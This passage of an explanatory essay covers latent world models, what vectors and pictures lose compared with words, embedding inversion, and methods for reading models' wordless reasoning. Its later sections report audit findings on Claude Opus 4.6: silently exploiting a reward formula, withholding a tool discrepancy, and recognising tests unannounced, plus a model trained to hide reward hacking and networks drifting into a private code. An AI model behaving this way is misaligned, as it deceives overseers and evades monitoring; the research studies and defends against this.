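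Looking further ahead helps but takes more computation. For distant goals, planning only five steps ahead while taking in new camera images succeeded 30% of the time. Planning all the way to the goal without new images succeeded 47% of the time, and following nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration succeeded 76% of the time.

Another remedy is to change how the planner measures distance. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) links each encoding in LeWM's training data to its close neighbours and measures distance along the shortest route through these links. On two simple benchmark tasks, success at reaching the most distant goals tested rose from 27% to 95% (TwoRoom) and from 81% to 100% (Reacher). The method works only where the training data contains a route.

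Small distances can also mislead. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that an encoding may record an object's position and orientation accurately even though these barely affect the distance between encodings. A planner could then prefer an outcome with the right background and the cup upside down. To fix this, the researchers train the encoder so that distances between encodings follow distances between the real states, but someone must then decide which features of the state matter.

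Another successor, *RoboJEPA* (2026), keeps Meta's video encoder and trains larger predictors on data from several types of robot. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes systems that plan at more than one level, which might let a machine find for itself the subgoals that people supplied to V-JEPA 2-AC.

### Promises, laws and proofs

A picture can show a cup on a shelf, but it is unclear what picture would represent a kept promise. Two scenes can look identical even though someone made a promise in only one of them. A law usually rules out many outcomes rather than describing one to aim for. Anyone who could encode a finished proof as a goal would already have the proof, and a draft that differs from it by one symbol may be worthless. Assran and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem, that people would often find it more natural to state a goal in language, and leave language-based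 goals to future work.

In LeCun's 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the planner minimises a cost, which can be any function that scores a predicted state. Distance to a picture is only a simple example. LeCun also proposed several levels of prediction. Lower levels would predict details over short periods, while higher levels would predict abstract descriptions over longer periods and set goals for the levels below. Choices at the top could be discrete, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. On this view, a promise could be represented as a cost that rises in any predicted future where the robot breaks it.

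This answers the objection in principle, but it shifts the difficulty to the cost function and the encoder. The system has to learn what counts as breaking a promise, and its encodings have to represent that someone made one. Silent video helps little with either. The robot experiments tested positions and movements, so they provide no evidence about cost functions that depend on things like promises.

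People who expect language models to be enough reply that text contains promises, laws and proofs, along with centuries of argument about them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced the text. Proofs are the strongest evidence for this view. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written its proofs in ordinary language. The argument is weaker for physical skills, because people rarely write down how wide to open a hand before picking up a box.

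A robot can also use both words and image-like vectors. Alrasheed and colleagues took a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, had it propose eight actions at a time, and used a world model to choose the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the target. The success rate across sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. The instruction can stay in words because the vectors are needed only to predict the next few movements.

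## What compact codes and pictures leave out

A planner that measures the distance to a goal picture has no obvious way to represent a condition such as "unless". Critics of wordless reasoning argue more broadly that any medium denser than ordinary language loses nuance. Nuance has a definition that researchers can test. Two expressions differ in nuance if, in at least one situation, they support different conclusions or call for different actions. A medium keeps the difference if the recipient still draws the right conclusion in each case.

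Small changes to the delivery robot's orders illustrate the kinds of meaning most at risk:

| Kind of meaning | Two versions | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The dog is loose" / "The dog is not loose" | Whether the yard is safe |
| Condition | "Use the side door unless the dog is loose" / "if the dog is loose" | Whether the robot meets the dog |
| Quantity | "One dog is loose" / "Both dogs are loose" | How many dogs to look for |
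| Who did what to whom | "The dog bit the postman" / "The postman bit the dog" | Which of them to avoid |
| Names and numbers | "Deliver to 16 Mill Lane" / "61 Mill Lane" | Who gets the parcel |
| Confidence | "The dog is loose" / "The dog may be loose" | Whether it is worth checking first |
| Tone | "Lovely dog", said warmly / said through gritted teeth | Whether to keep away |

Replacing "parcel" with "package" doesn't change what the robot should do, so a medium that doesn't distinguish the two words loses nothing that matters here.

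Several of these differences depend on words that don't name anything. In the *Brown Book*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses Augustine's description of learning to speak as learning the names of things. He says that anyone who describes it that way is thinking of words like "man", "sugar" and "table", and not primarily of "today", "not", "but" and "perhaps". "Perhaps" is much harder to draw than "sugar".

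### "Unless" in a sketch

The instruction "Take the parcel through the side door unless the dog is loose" tells a robot both when to use the side door and when not to. A sketch with an arrow to the door and a dog on a chain shows only when to use it. From the sketch, the robot can't tell whether the chain is a condition for using the door, a record of how things were that morning, or a background detail. It also can't tell what to do if the dog is shut indoors. The written instruction covers that case, because a dog shut indoors isn't loose.

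A second panel shows the missing case, with the dog off its chain and the arrow crossed out. But the robot then has to know that a cross means "don't" and that the panels show alternatives. Someone used to comics would read them as a story in which the robot delivers the parcel and the dog then breaks its chain. A flowchart removes that ambiguity with a branching symbol, which people have to learn just as they learn a word.

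Pictures also contain details that nobody intended. Any dog the robot draws has a particular size and a chain of a particular length. Mental pictures are specific in the same way. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be of no particular kind, "all and none of these at once". Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, invited readers to try to form such an idea, but any triangle a person pictures has particular angles.

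A commenter on *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles*, an essay on LessWrong, asked readers to picture a man walking down a street and turning into a drugstore. Many put him on one side of the street, and one gave him a cowboy hat, though the prompt mentioned neither detail. The commenter, who thinks mostly in images, complained that such extras are distracting and can cause problems in mathematics and science. A robot that reasons by drawing could make a more serious mistake if it treated the length of chain it happened to draw as a fact about the yard.

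Berkeley answered this difficulty by arguing that a particular figure can stand for all others of its kind if the reasoning doesn't depend on its peculiarities. Suppose someone draws a right-angled triangle with two equal sides and proves that its angles add up to 180 degrees. The proof holds for every triangle because it doesn't use the right angle or the equal sides. This works only if the reasoner keeps track of which features the proof used, and the drawing doesn't record that.

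A picture can also contain too little. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a picture of an old man on a steep path could show him walking up it or sliding backwards down it. Nyíri (2006), in *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures*, points out that the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1975 paraphrase left out the end of the example, where Wittgenstein says that a Martian might describe the man as sliding, and that he doesn't need to explain why we don't. In other words, shared habits settle what most pictures mean. Nyíri also notes that Wittgenstein's papers contain some 1,300 diagrams, which would have been pointless if he had thought pictures mean nothing without a verbal explanation.

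Habit doesn't always determine how we read a picture. Wittgenstein also mentions a picture of a boxer in a certain stance, which could show someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood. The picture is the same each time, so only its use shows whether the message includes a "not".

The person who forms an image may already know what it means. Nyíri quotes Pylyshyn, a critic of mental pictures, as saying that he would know what the images of the man on the hill represented if they were his own. A model that draws between written sentences is in a similar position because its earlier text is still in its input. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for a planner that uses only images, or for a person who looks at the drawing later.

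Captions, conventions and sequences can restore much of what a single picture lacks. A second frame shows which way the old man is moving, and a red circle with a bar through it means "no" to drivers who share no language. Wittgenstein considered how someone could act out a negation, showing that they understand "The book is not red" by throwing away the red before making a model. But captions are made of words, and conventions have to be learned like words, so these remedies support combining pictures with language more than they support replacing it.

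Current image generators also have trouble depicting negation. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tested eleven model configurations on prompts of one to four statements each. Of the 211,200 images generated, 75% were wrong. Prompts with more statements offer more chances to fail, but 59% of the individual statements failed too. Some of these failures were not about negation, since generating too many objects accounted for 10.5% of them and undetected objects for 9.6%.

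Even a correct image can be hard to interpret. If the prompt specifies that a dog is not on a sofa, an image passes as long as the dog isn't on one, though the generator may have ignored the sofa. *NegT2IBench* treats such passes as weaker evidence than images that clearly show another relation, such as a dog beside the sofa.

### Encoding a sentence and getting it back

A vector doesn't have to look like anything, so in principle it can represent "unless" without special difficulty. An obvious way to test how well a vector preserves a sentence is to encode the sentence, decode the vector and compare the result with the original. Barrault and colleagues did this with about 500,000 sentences before they trained their Large Concept Model, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. Sentences of more than 250 characters scored noticeably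 worse, which is one reason the researchers split long sentences.

However, BLEU is a poor measure of nuance. Suppose the decoder returned the robot's instruction as "take the parcel through the side door if the dog is loose". The standard version of BLEU, which counts matching phrases of up to four words, would score this dangerous mistake 0.73 out of 1. It would score "bring the package in by the side door unless the dog is loose" only 0.58, even though that version keeps the meaning.

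A concept model never predicts vectors exactly, so Barrault and colleagues also tested how well SONAR's vectors tolerate errors. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors and decoded the results. The decoded text lost the original's exact wording faster than its general meaning. Long sentences lost only 1–2% when encoded and decoded without noise, but noise damaged them more than short ones.

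The most fragile 5% of vectors typically represented web links, references, identification numbers, numerical entries or text that mixed languages. A small error can do more harm in this material than in ordinary prose, since a single wrong digit makes an address useless. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR's training data contained little of this material, and a decoder with further training was indeed more robust to noise. They also suggest using fragility to filter difficult examples out of the training data. That might make training easier, but it would leave the concept model with fewer exact figures to learn from.

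Privacy researchers have studied the same round trip as an attack, because companies often store vectors of their documents in databases. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) trained decoders for two encoders that come without one. The program generates a text, encodes it, compares the resulting vector with the target and revises the text, up to 50 times. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from one encoder's vectors. With an OpenAI encoder, it recovered 61% of passages of about that length but only 8% of passages that averaged 81 tokens.

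The program recovered most of the words in those longer passages, but its errors were often in the details. It recovered 89% of patients' full names from the vectors of short clinical notes, but only 26% of the notes exactly. In one note, it changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" and "remains orally intubated" to "remains intubated orally". The reordering is harmless, but the wrong name could put the record in another patient's file. The program recovered generic words such as "arrived" most reliably and specific descriptions such as "invasive ventilation - stop 4:00 pm" least reliably.

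*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) later tested newer commercial encoders on passages of only 60 to 80 characters. The highest rate of exact recovery was 47.4%, for a set of health-related requests. The recovery program made only five corrections and considered one guess at a time, so the lower figure doesn't show that newer vectors contain less information. For every kind of prose, the recovered text scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the original. The paper did not count names and numbers separately, so that score could hide many errors like "Arpson".

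These encoders were built for document search, which doesn't require preserving every word. A vector optimised for storage can hold far more. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a book, or 792 tokens of random words, from one vector. It reproduced more of the book because it could predict much of the text without the vector. In both cases, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty by a similar amount, between 4,500 and 4,900 bits.

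The robot's instruction would take up a tiny part of that space. But the test required only 99% of tokens to be correct, which allows up to 15 errors in 1,568, and a missing "not" could be one of them. The researchers also gave the model the correct preceding text before each prediction, so one error couldn't cause others. *Memory Tokens* (2025) used a harder test, in which an unmodified model wrote the stored text word by word, building on its own output. The model could still reproduce the original sequence from a single vector.

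### Storing a distinction and using it

Those models only had to repeat the text. Researchers could test whether a robot uses a stored condition by giving it the vector for "use the side door only if the dog is loose" and, in separate trials, the vector for "use the side door unless the dog is loose". They would try each vector once with the dog chained and once with it loose. A robot that uses the distinction will go through the side door when the dog is loose under the first instruction and when it is chained under the second. A robot that responds only to "side door" will go through in all four trials, even if a decoder could recover every word from both vectors.

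Research on negation shows that a vector can store information that a model barely uses. Many encoders give "a dog barking" and "no dog barking" similar vectors, partly because both are about dogs. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measured this effect in two models that match descriptions with sound recordings. Removing the negation from a description changed its vector no more than rewording the description did. In one of the models, WAVE-7B, negating a sound moved the vector only 12% as far as replacing it with a different sound.

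WAVE-7B also had trouble distinguishing which sound was negated. Descriptions like "rain without thunder" and "thunder without rain" had a similarity of 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 between a description and a bare list of its sounds. A search for either could easily return a recording of a thunderstorm. The result was better for language models' internal vectors, where moving "clever" from the poet to the spy usually changed the model's behaviour as intended.

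Some encoders capture negation better than others. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared how far a sentence's vector moves when the sentence is negated and when it is garbled. If a vector represents meaning, adding "not" should move it further than scrambling a few letters. One encoder passed this test, but FastText, an older one, put negated sentences closer to the original than garbled ones. With another encoder, negation became harder to detect as sentences got longer.

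A small difference between two vectors can still be reliable, so these tests don't prove that the negation is missing. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" in a model that matches text with images. The difference was 31% as long as the original vector and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts. Used alone, the difference ranked an image without X above an image with X about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper concludes that the vector encodes negation and that the failure comes from how the system uses it.

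The trouble comes from matching by overall similarity. Leaving aside adjustments for length, the score for an image is

score("not X", image) = score("X", image) + score(difference, image)

The last term averaged −0.017 for images that contained X and +0.008 for images that didn't. It therefore favours images without X, as it should, but the first term favours images of X and is usually much larger. A system that reversed the ranking in response to "not" could use the same vectors correctly.

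Improving the encoder alone may therefore achieve little. *NegT2IBench* tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early image generator, with a text encoder designed to handle negation. The new encoder raised the generator's accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

These tests cover confidence less than negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses a test that compares a statement with its negation, a version that begins "There is no evidence that", and a hedged version. The target similarities are −1, 0 and 1 respectively. The order is sensible, but an encoder that ignored "may" would score perfectly on the hedged pairs. For the robot, "the dog may be loose" is a reason to look first. The tests also cover quantity poorly, and the fragility of numerical entries in SONAR is at best indirect evidence about whether a code distinguishes "one dog" from "both dogs".

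Models that reason in words don't always use the distinctions in those words either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy changes dramatically when the same negation is written as a prefix ("improbable") instead of "not" ("not probable"). The paper also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation. A fair comparison would have to test words and vectors on the same pairs of instructions and score what the model does with them.

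### What words leave out

Supporters of vectors and pictures can reply that words are the lossy medium. Nyíri quotes Wittgenstein's remark that ordinary language has no means of describing a particular shade of colour, such as the brown of his table. A photograph shows it at once. More generally, *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles* calls a word a label attached to a richer, wordless concept. "Apple" takes up five bytes, but drawing an apple from scratch takes many more, so the word works only because the reader already knows what apples look like.

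Doubt is harder still to put into words. Suppose the robot is unsure of the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the yard, including whether the dog is chained, whether the gate is open and whether anyone is home. The answers may be linked, since an open gate makes it more likely that the dog has wandered off. Recording exactly how likely each combination is would take 1,023 separate numbers (2<sup>10</sup> − 1). That is too many to write out in prose, but a vector with several thousand entries could have room for them. The robot might need those links later to update its estimates about the dog when it sees the gate.

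A writer can state the most important links in a sentence ("if the gate is open, the dog is probably out"). This is often enough, but the writer has to decide in advance which links will matter. A model using a vector could postpone that decision, just as it can represent several of a parcel's possible routes in a continuous thought before settling on one.

A vector might also keep several readings of an ambiguous instruction. If the neighbours have a dog too, "the dog" could mean either animal. The sentence leaves both readings open but doesn't show how likely each one is. A sketch has to show the chain in one yard or the other. A vector could record that the customer's own dog is four times as likely, and the robot could act on that estimate until it learned more.

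Writing also leaves out most of a speaker's tone of voice. A vector made from a recording could preserve the tone of "lovely dog" said through gritted teeth, depending on how the encoder was trained. Barrault and colleagues explain that SONAR's speech encoders were trained to imitate its text encoder. Such training does little to make a speech encoder preserve anything that the transcript lacks.

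Two experiments described earlier give this side of the argument some support. Vectors did better than video captions in one and better than a list of the nearest tokens in the other. But captions and token lists are weak substitutes, and a careful paragraph might have done as well as the vectors.

A vector could also hold more than training teaches a model to put there. The robot's vector will contain the 1,023 probabilities only if keeping them reduced errors during training. When Coconut used too many continuous thoughts, they lost the difference between adding and multiplying, which one written symbol would have kept.

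### A thought that words could not replace

The strongest claim for wordless reasoning is that some useful thoughts can't be put into words. To test it, researchers would first have to show that a particular vector matters, for instance by checking whether the model's answers get worse when they replace the vector with noise. Several models with image-like vectors have already failed this test.

Next, they would replace the vector with a description. The best available describer, human or machine, would write at most L words about what the vector represents, and the model would continue from that text. Let A(v) be its accuracy with the vector and A(d<sub>L</sub>) its accuracy with the best description of length L. The quantity to watch is

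gap(L) = A(v) − A(d<sub>L</sub>)

Suppose the model scores 90% with the vector and 50% with noise. If a 20-word description gives 70% and a 200-word description gives 89%, then 200 words can express almost everything useful in the vector. If the score is still 70% with 2,000 words, the vector probably contains something that the describer can't express.

For the comparison to be fair, the model would have to train on descriptions as thoroughly as on vectors. Otherwise it might do worse with descriptions just because the format was unfamiliar. A long description also gives the model more positions at which to compute, which can help even when those positions contain only dots. The researchers could control for this by adding enough dots after the vector to match the description's length.

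They would also have to forbid the describer from copying out the vector's digits. A vector is a finite list of numbers, so in theory a few thousand tokens of text could reproduce it exactly. A better rule is that the description must let a reader who has never seen the vector answer new questions about the problem, such as what the robot should do if the gate turns out to be shut.

Even a persistent gap would be evidence only about the describers and vocabulary used. Wittgenstein's brown has no everyday name, but a paint manufacturer could give it a code, and anyone with the colour chart could then mix it. Researchers might invent a term for whatever the descriptions kept missing and see whether the gap closes. Finding no gap would be easier to interpret, because one ordinary paragraph that can replace the vector is enough to show that words could have expressed the thought.

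## How people could read thoughts that are not in words

People need a good way to describe vectors before they can test whether words could replace them or monitor a model that reasons in vectors. The least demanding method uses only the model's own output weights. Others require problems with known intermediate results, extra language models to translate the vectors, or control over the reasoning model's training.

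### The nearest words

A language model's output weights can roughly translate a continuous thought into words. They normally turn the final hidden state into a score for every token. Continuous thoughts skip this step, but researchers can apply it to them and list the highest-scoring tokens, a technique they call vocabulary projection. In an invented example, if the vector is (2, 1) and the weights for "30", "40" and "dog" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the scores are 3, 2 and −2, so "30" is the highest-scoring token.

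Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, applied this to GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, each trained with both Coconut and CODI. One problem asks how long Carmen spends solving 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, 3 and 10 were among the nearest tokens to one vector, and 30 was the nearest to the next. A later vector was close to 5 and 8, followed by one closest to 40, and finally 70.

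To see how common this is, the researchers wrote a program that works backwards from the answer, looking for the numbers in each step among the ten nearest tokens of earlier vectors. For problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the program found a complete valid solution 65% of the time, or 93% when it could take a step's starting numbers from the question. The other three models mostly stored results without the numbers that produced them, so the program found solutions for only 8% to 17% of their correct answers, or 65% to 71% when it could use numbers from the question. Coincidence explains little of this, because when the program looked for solutions borrowed from five other problems, it found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time.

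This search requires a known solution, which an overseer usually won't have, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second program that generates possible solutions itself. It takes the highest-scoring whole number for each vector and looks for a calculation that could have produced it. If the number is 30 and might have come from 10 × 3, the program changes the 3 in the question to a 4 and checks whether the number becomes 40. It makes three such checks for every step.

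On 460 problems with suitable numbers, the program found a solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 when each step had to pass one check, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. It succeeded much less often when the answer was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points, so failing to find a readable solution is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. On the larger model, the share of solutions that passed fell by up to 49 points for Coconut.

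A list of ten tokens is also only a summary. In three of the four models, the top ten usually held at least 90% of the total probability, but in CODI on Llama it took about 5,000 tokens to reach that share. Operators such as "+" and "×" rarely appeared in any of the lists. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that the nearest tokens could not fully replace CODI's vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that these models learned from written solutions, and that a model trained to use vectors from the start might be much harder to read this way.

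### Changing the vector and leaving the question alone

A vector can look meaningful and have no effect on the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked for this by cutting the latent reasoning short. On school arithmetic, the models needed at least some of their vectors. On two logic tests, ProntoQA and ProsQA, they almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. The researchers also trained models to answer in three ways: directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in vectors. This gave all three modes the same training. On the logic tests, these models' direct answers scored within 0.4 points of their answers after reasoning in vectors.

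This further weakens the case that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching in its vectors, though the model may still search while it reads the question. Zhu and colleagues measured parallel search in a two-layer network, which may depend on its vectors more than GPT-2 does.

Even on arithmetic, where the models do use their vectors, the altered questions don't show that the number in a vector led to the answer. Changing 3 crosswords to 4 changes the number in the vector from 30 to 40 and the answer from 70 to 80, but both changes would also happen if the model reached its answer without using that vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

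A better test changes the vector and leaves the question as it was. Suppose researchers edit Carmen's vector so that it stands for 50 instead of 30. If the model adds the stored number to 40, it should now answer 90. If it still answers 70, it either doesn't use the vector or works out 30 again from the question, which is still in its input. If it answers 12, the edit has probably just damaged the vector. As a control, researchers can make a random edit of the same size to measure how much any disturbance that large changes the answer.

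Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, first read a model's vectors and then altered them. To read them, they trained a probe, a small add-on that learns to recover known information from vectors. Their probe was a simple linear map from continuous thoughts to the hidden states of a model that writes the same steps in words. The map brought the two sets of vectors much closer together, so the continuous thoughts do contain information about the written steps. But a probe shows only that someone could extract the information. A powerful probe can even compute part of the answer itself, for instance by finding 10 and 3 in a vector and multiplying them, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

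They then intervened in several ways and counted how often the final answer changed.

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early vector in the direction that most favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace the vectors with those from another problem | 2.5% |
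| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning steps and that early vectors are especially important. Almost nine answers in ten stayed the same with no vectors. Swapping in another problem's vectors changed one answer in forty, while swapping in another problem's written reasoning changed nearly all of them. They stress that swapped-in vectors shifted the probabilities towards the other problem's answer more often than swapped-in text did, but those shifts were usually too small to change the model's answer.

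The targeted edits had more effect, and similar edits raised accuracy on several tests by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These results show that the vectors can influence the answer, but not what the vectors mean. The researchers chose the edits to favour an answer, and a small edit of that kind can change the answer whether the vector stands for 30, 40 or nothing in particular. The edit that moved "clever" from the poet to the spy was more informative, because the researchers predicted a specific new behaviour from a specific change in meaning.

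Interventions have limits too. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) recommends treating latent thoughts as states of a hidden computation rather than hidden explanations, and using controls and causal tests before interpreting them. It cautions that an intervention may push the model into states it never normally enters, fit more than one explanation, or hold only locally. For example, an edit that turns 70 into 90 in Carmen's problem might do nothing useful in a problem about money. The paper also points out that a bad reading can be worse than none, since it may lead people to monitor the wrong features and miss the computation that causes harm.

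### Translating a vector into sentences

Probes and edits work best when researchers already know what they are looking for, and an auditor often doesn't. In May 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a more open-ended method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations, which are vectors from inside that model, in ordinary sentences. They trained a further model to turn the descriptions back into vectors. They used the method on models that write their reasoning in words, so the vectors come from partway through a pass and are not continuous thoughts.

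The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a single vector in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a shortened copy of the same model, receives only the description and has to reproduce the original vector.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never received such a vector as input. The researchers therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text. They trained the verbaliser to write each summary from the vector at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After that, nobody told the verbaliser what to write. Training repeated these steps:

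1. Take a vector h from the model as it reads some text.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions z of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector, AR(z).
4. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions that gave a close match, and adjust the reconstructor to make its matches closer.

The quantity that both models learn to reduce is the average squared distance

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

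and the researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gave a squared error of 0.5 and the descriptions cut it to 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The initial summaries scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. A shorter account for general readers, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes the explanations as becoming more informative as the reconstructions improve. In the technical paper, some of those improvements are small. On one classification test, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

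### What the translations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions had mentioned Russian before that, and well before the model wrote any. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

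In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to calculate a sum, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate technique that traces which internal features contribute to an output supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model wrote its answer, so the researchers did not take this as evidence that it had planned to deceive.

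They also tested some descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and normally ended it with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the descriptions already referred to a rabbit. The researchers rewrote "rabbit" as "mouse", "habit" as "house" and "carrot" as "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both the old and new descriptions into vectors. They added the difference to the model's own vector:

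new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

A second experiment produced an effect that can't be explained by an edit making the words it adds more likely. Adding "mouse" to a description might do only that, without changing any plan. In the second experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting difference to a single vector. The model gave odd numbers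 much more often, and more often than after a random change, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

The method also picked up signs that Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test, which matters because a model may behave differently when it does. The researchers looked at 50 vectors from each response and counted the response if the description of any one vector referred to an evaluation. They counted more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of test conversations. In 7 of those 10 sets, the model never wrote about being tested. They also counted two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the tests more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

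However, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions missed the model's written references to testing. This is partly because only 50 of thousands of positions were sampled, but even the descriptions for words right next to those references didn't mention a test. An overseer therefore can't treat the lack of any mention of a test in the descriptions as evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

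Reading every thought would take a lot of computation. If the same method worked on continuous thoughts, describing CODI's six vectors could take nearly 3,000 tokens, while the same reasoning written as equations takes about 27. Developers would probably check only a sample, or only cases that another monitor had flagged.

### Why good reconstruction does not prove a description true

Reconstruction tests whether one network can recover a vector from another network's text. The networks can use that text differently from how people would read it. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some verbalisers ended up producing garbled text, in effect a private code between the two networks, even as the reconstruction score rose.

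Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the finished systems by rewording descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. They still expect that enough further training would produce a code.

A readable description can also help reconstruction when it is false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a claim that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of Korean royal annals. The text never mentioned them, but the claim moved the reconstructor's output towards Korean history, which is roughly the right area for the vector. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on the right subject hurt more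 than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to identify which claims were false. Verbalisers' descriptions contained false claims about as often at the end of training as at the beginning, although the score had improved a great deal.

The score is also a poor guide to small but important distinctions. Suppose a robot's vector for "the dog is not loose" lies at a distance of 1 from the average vector and only 0.1 from the vector for "the dog is loose". A verbaliser that drops the "not" adds a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, and so loses only about one point out of a hundred, though the mistake would matter much more than that to the robot's owner. Some encoders do place a sentence and its negation very close together.

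A score of 0.7 means that the description leaves 30% of the variation in the vector unexplained, but the score alone doesn't show whether the missing part is noise or a crucial detail. It may include content that words can't easily express, or the description may just be too short or the reconstructor too weak. Researchers could test whether the missing part matters by replacing the original vector in the model with the reconstructed one and checking which kinds of problem, if any, the model then fails to solve.

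A translator's descriptions also depend on which layer the vectors come from. The researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward system and to conceal this. Descriptions of vectors from just before the middle of the network often referred to those flaws, and automated auditors used them to find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits the reward system had produced, but not the reward system itself. So something missing from the descriptions at one layer may still be expressible in words.

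For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, and give more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur at several neighbouring words. This is sensible for an investigator but less helpful for a monitor that has to decide within a second whether the side door is safe.

### Training a model to explain its own vectors

Instead of building a translator afterwards, developers can train a model to produce vectors that it can translate itself. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, call this Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning. The model produces a few continuous thoughts and answers the question. In a separate step, the same model receives only those vectors, without the question or any image, and has to write out the reasoning. Training adds the two errors together:

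L = L<sub>answer</sub> + L<sub>explanation</sub>

The model can't see the question when it writes the explanation, so the vectors must contain all the information the explanation is based on. SIM-CoT, by contrast, used a second network to write out the steps.

The table shows the results for a vision-language model, averaged over six tests, and for a language model on school arithmetic. The token counts don't include the explanation, which the model writes only on request.

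| Model and method | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained for this purpose | 62.9% | 50 tokens |
| The same, trained on written reasoning | 61.3% | 219 tokens |
| The same, latent reasoning without explanation training | 61.5% | 16 tokens |
| The same, self-explainable latent reasoning | 63.7% | 16 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 1B, written reasoning | 64.1% | Over 150 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 30.8% | 6 vectors |
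| Llama 3.2 1B, self-explainable latent reasoning | 42.5% | 6 vectors |

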